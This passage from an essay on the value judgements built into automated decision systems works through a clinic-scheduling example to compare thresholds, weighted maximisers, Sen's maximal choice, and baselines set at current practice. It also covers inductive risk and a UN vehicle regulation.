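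Suppose that each village in the clinic example needs five hours, and that the machine's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one hour. Plan C, with an estimated five hours, then has an even chance of giving the third village enough, and plan B has an 84 per cent chance. The threshold stays at five hours however sure the health service wants to be. If it wants to be 80 per cent sure, which by the formula means that it counts a shortfall as four times as bad as needlessly rejecting a good plan, B passes and C fails. If it wants to be 95 per cent sure, neither passes.

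Choosing the fraction q involves a similar comparison. The earlier calculation, which gave a best q of 0.2 for an average hidden harm of 0.02, treated a unit of hidden harm as being as bad as a unit of score is good. If we count harm as three times as bad, the best q rises to √(2 × 3 × 0.02), or about 0.35, although none of the facts have changed.

Setting a maximiser's weights also requires a value judgement. Suppose research on how much people benefit from a clinic puts the extra weight w for the third village between 1.3 and 1.7. If the designers choose 1.4 and the right figure is 1.6, the third village gets one hour when it should get five. If they err in the other direction, each near village loses three hours. The midpoint, 1.5, produces an exact tie between A and C, so the designers still have to decide which error they would rather make.

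Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner's argument on the grounds that scientists should report probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. Rudner had already answered this kind of objection by saying that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.9. But a person can be 90 per cent confident without accepting any statement about her own confidence, so this answer may not be enough. Isaac Levi objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's later defenders, including Douglas, have not refuted either objection.

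Both objections concern what scientists do, and they are much weaker when a machine acts on its own estimates. A machine that sends the clinic out on plan C has acted, whatever we say it believes. Designers can still use Jeffrey's division of labour by having the machine report a 50 per cent chance that C is adequate and letting an official choose. The official then makes the final judgement instead of the engineers, but the engineers still have to decide how to handle the doubtful labels.

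### When no plan is best

The health service may find that it cannot settle on a single weight. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging the options, and the clinic does have to go somewhere on Monday. The economist and philosopher distinguishes the optimal from the maximal. An optimal option is at least as good as every other. A maximal option is one that is not worse than any other, which is a weaker condition when some options cannot be ranked against each other. (A maximal option, despite the name, need not have the highest score on any measure.)

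Suppose the villages agree only that one plan is better than another if it gives no village fewer hours and at least one village more. By that test, A, B and C are all maximal and none is optimal. Suppose they then agree that w lies between 1.3 and 1.7. C beats B at every weight in that range, so B drops out. A and C remain because each beats the other at some weights in the range.

There is no best option here, so the most anyone can ask is that the machine avoid a plan that is worse than another. Sen argues in *Reason and Justice*, a revised lecture from 2016, that reasoning can properly end at such a point. If a machine maximises a numerical score, its designers have to pick one value of w before it can compute anything, so its ranking of A and C doesn't show this kind of disagreement.

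Choosing a maximal option differs from satisficing. A fourth plan of 6, 6 and 5 hours meets a threshold of 5 hours for each village, but it isn't maximal, because C gives two villages another hour each and takes nothing from the third. Plan A is maximal by the villages' first test but fails the threshold. A health service that wants both protections can have the machine discard plans below the threshold and then discard any that another plan beats outright. B and C would remain, and further evidence about the road wouldn't determine which to choose.

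### Judging a machine against current practice

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* that public bodies should set the threshold at their current practice. They say a model must do better than the organisation's existing rule, routine or informal habit, but need not be perfect. They reason that a deployed model changes the situation it was trained on. When a prosecutor's office uses scores to decide which cases get attention, it also changes which witnesses its staff interview and what evidence they analyse, so the best model today may not be the best next month.

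De Unánue and Sobrino give the example of a system for reducing pretrial incarceration, which they say led to a smaller and more equitable population in custody. The developers compared the system with the rule that court services already used to set priorities. A comparison with a hypothetical ideal allocation would have given the court nothing to act on. De Unánue and Sobrino add that an organisation has to describe its current practice before using it as a baseline, and that many resist because the description is embarrassing. Without a baseline, opponents of a system can keep demanding that it be "sufficiently good" without saying what would satisfy them.

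Judging a system by whether it beats existing practice gives that practice an authority it may not deserve. If a court holds far too many people before trial, a system that holds slightly fewer passes the test and may make the whole arrangement look modern and reviewed. The test also gives no reason to prefer a system that beats existing practice by a lot to one that beats it by a little.

Whether a plan counts as an improvement also depends on the measure. Suppose the clinic now opens for 9 hours in the first village, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. All three plans raise the total above 15, so they all pass if the measure is total hours. If the health service requires that no village lose hours, all three fail, because A takes an hour from the third village and B and C take at least two from the first. That rule rejects both plans that would help the worst-served village because the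 best-served one would lose hours. If the test is whether the worst-served village gains hours, B and C pass.

A baseline can also become harder to beat as the service updates it. If the service adopts A because it beats the old total, the total to beat becomes 21, and neither B nor C can replace A on that measure. If it had started with C, it could still have moved to A. De Unánue and Sobrino acknowledge that the definition of a baseline and the required improvement still need formal work. Their argument best supports beating the baseline as a minimum condition, since replacing a working rule with something worse is hard to defend. It gives much weaker support to stopping once an option meets that condition.

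### Who sets the number, and who can challenge it

De Unánue and Sobrino hold that objectives, definitions of fairness and resource limits are political decisions for stakeholders, not technicians, to make, and that the data scientist's job is to set out the possibilities and the consequences of each. People can make such decisions without noticing when they set a budget. If an outreach team can visit only 100 of the 1,000 people a model has scored, the cut-off is the score of the hundredth person in the ranking, which shifts if the budget changes.

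If stakeholders are to decide, they need a rule for settling disagreements. If each of the three villages votes for the plan that gives it the most hours, A beats either alternative by two votes to one. A majority vote thus gives the same result as maximising the total, and the third village still gets one hour despite being consulted. Protecting it would require a rule that the villages' vote cannot override, such as a minimum guaranteed in advance by the health service or a legislature. Who decides can also matter in itself because, as Sen notes, people's preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. The third village might accept C if an elected council chose it after hearing the village's case, but resent the same plan if it were a contractor's default setting.

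Most people find it easier to argue about a threshold than about a weight. Anyone in the third village can understand "at least five hours a week", count the hours, and complain if the clinic opens for only four. Under a maximiser with w = 1.4, the village gets one hour, and the machine has done exactly what its designers asked. To complain effectively, someone has to find the weight, work out that a value above 1.5 would have changed the plan, and argue for a higher one.

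One advantage of weights is that they make every trade-off explicit. A published w of 1.4 commits the health service to a definite view of what an hour is worth in each place. A published threshold doesn't specify the value of hours above it or how to choose between B and C, so an unpublished tie-breaker can hide many value judgements. Officials could make weights easier to dispute by publishing the plans that different values of w would produce, and make thresholds more transparent by publishing the tie-breaker too.

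Regulators have set a threshold of this kind for cars. United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that steer and brake by themselves while keeping to a motorway lane. Its guidance uses a simulation of an attentive human driver to determine which collisions the system has to avoid. The regulation does not require the lowest collision rate that engineers could achieve. When another car cuts in, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

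The drafters based the standard here on an attentive driver rather than an average one, but it is still limited to human ability. A computer may react faster than a person, so a system can meet the standard without preventing every collision it could. The people in the other car bear part of that risk, and they had no say in which system the buyer chose. But because the reaction times are public, an engineer or a victims' group can argue that 0.75 seconds is too generous and show which additional collisions a stricter figure would require a system to prevent.
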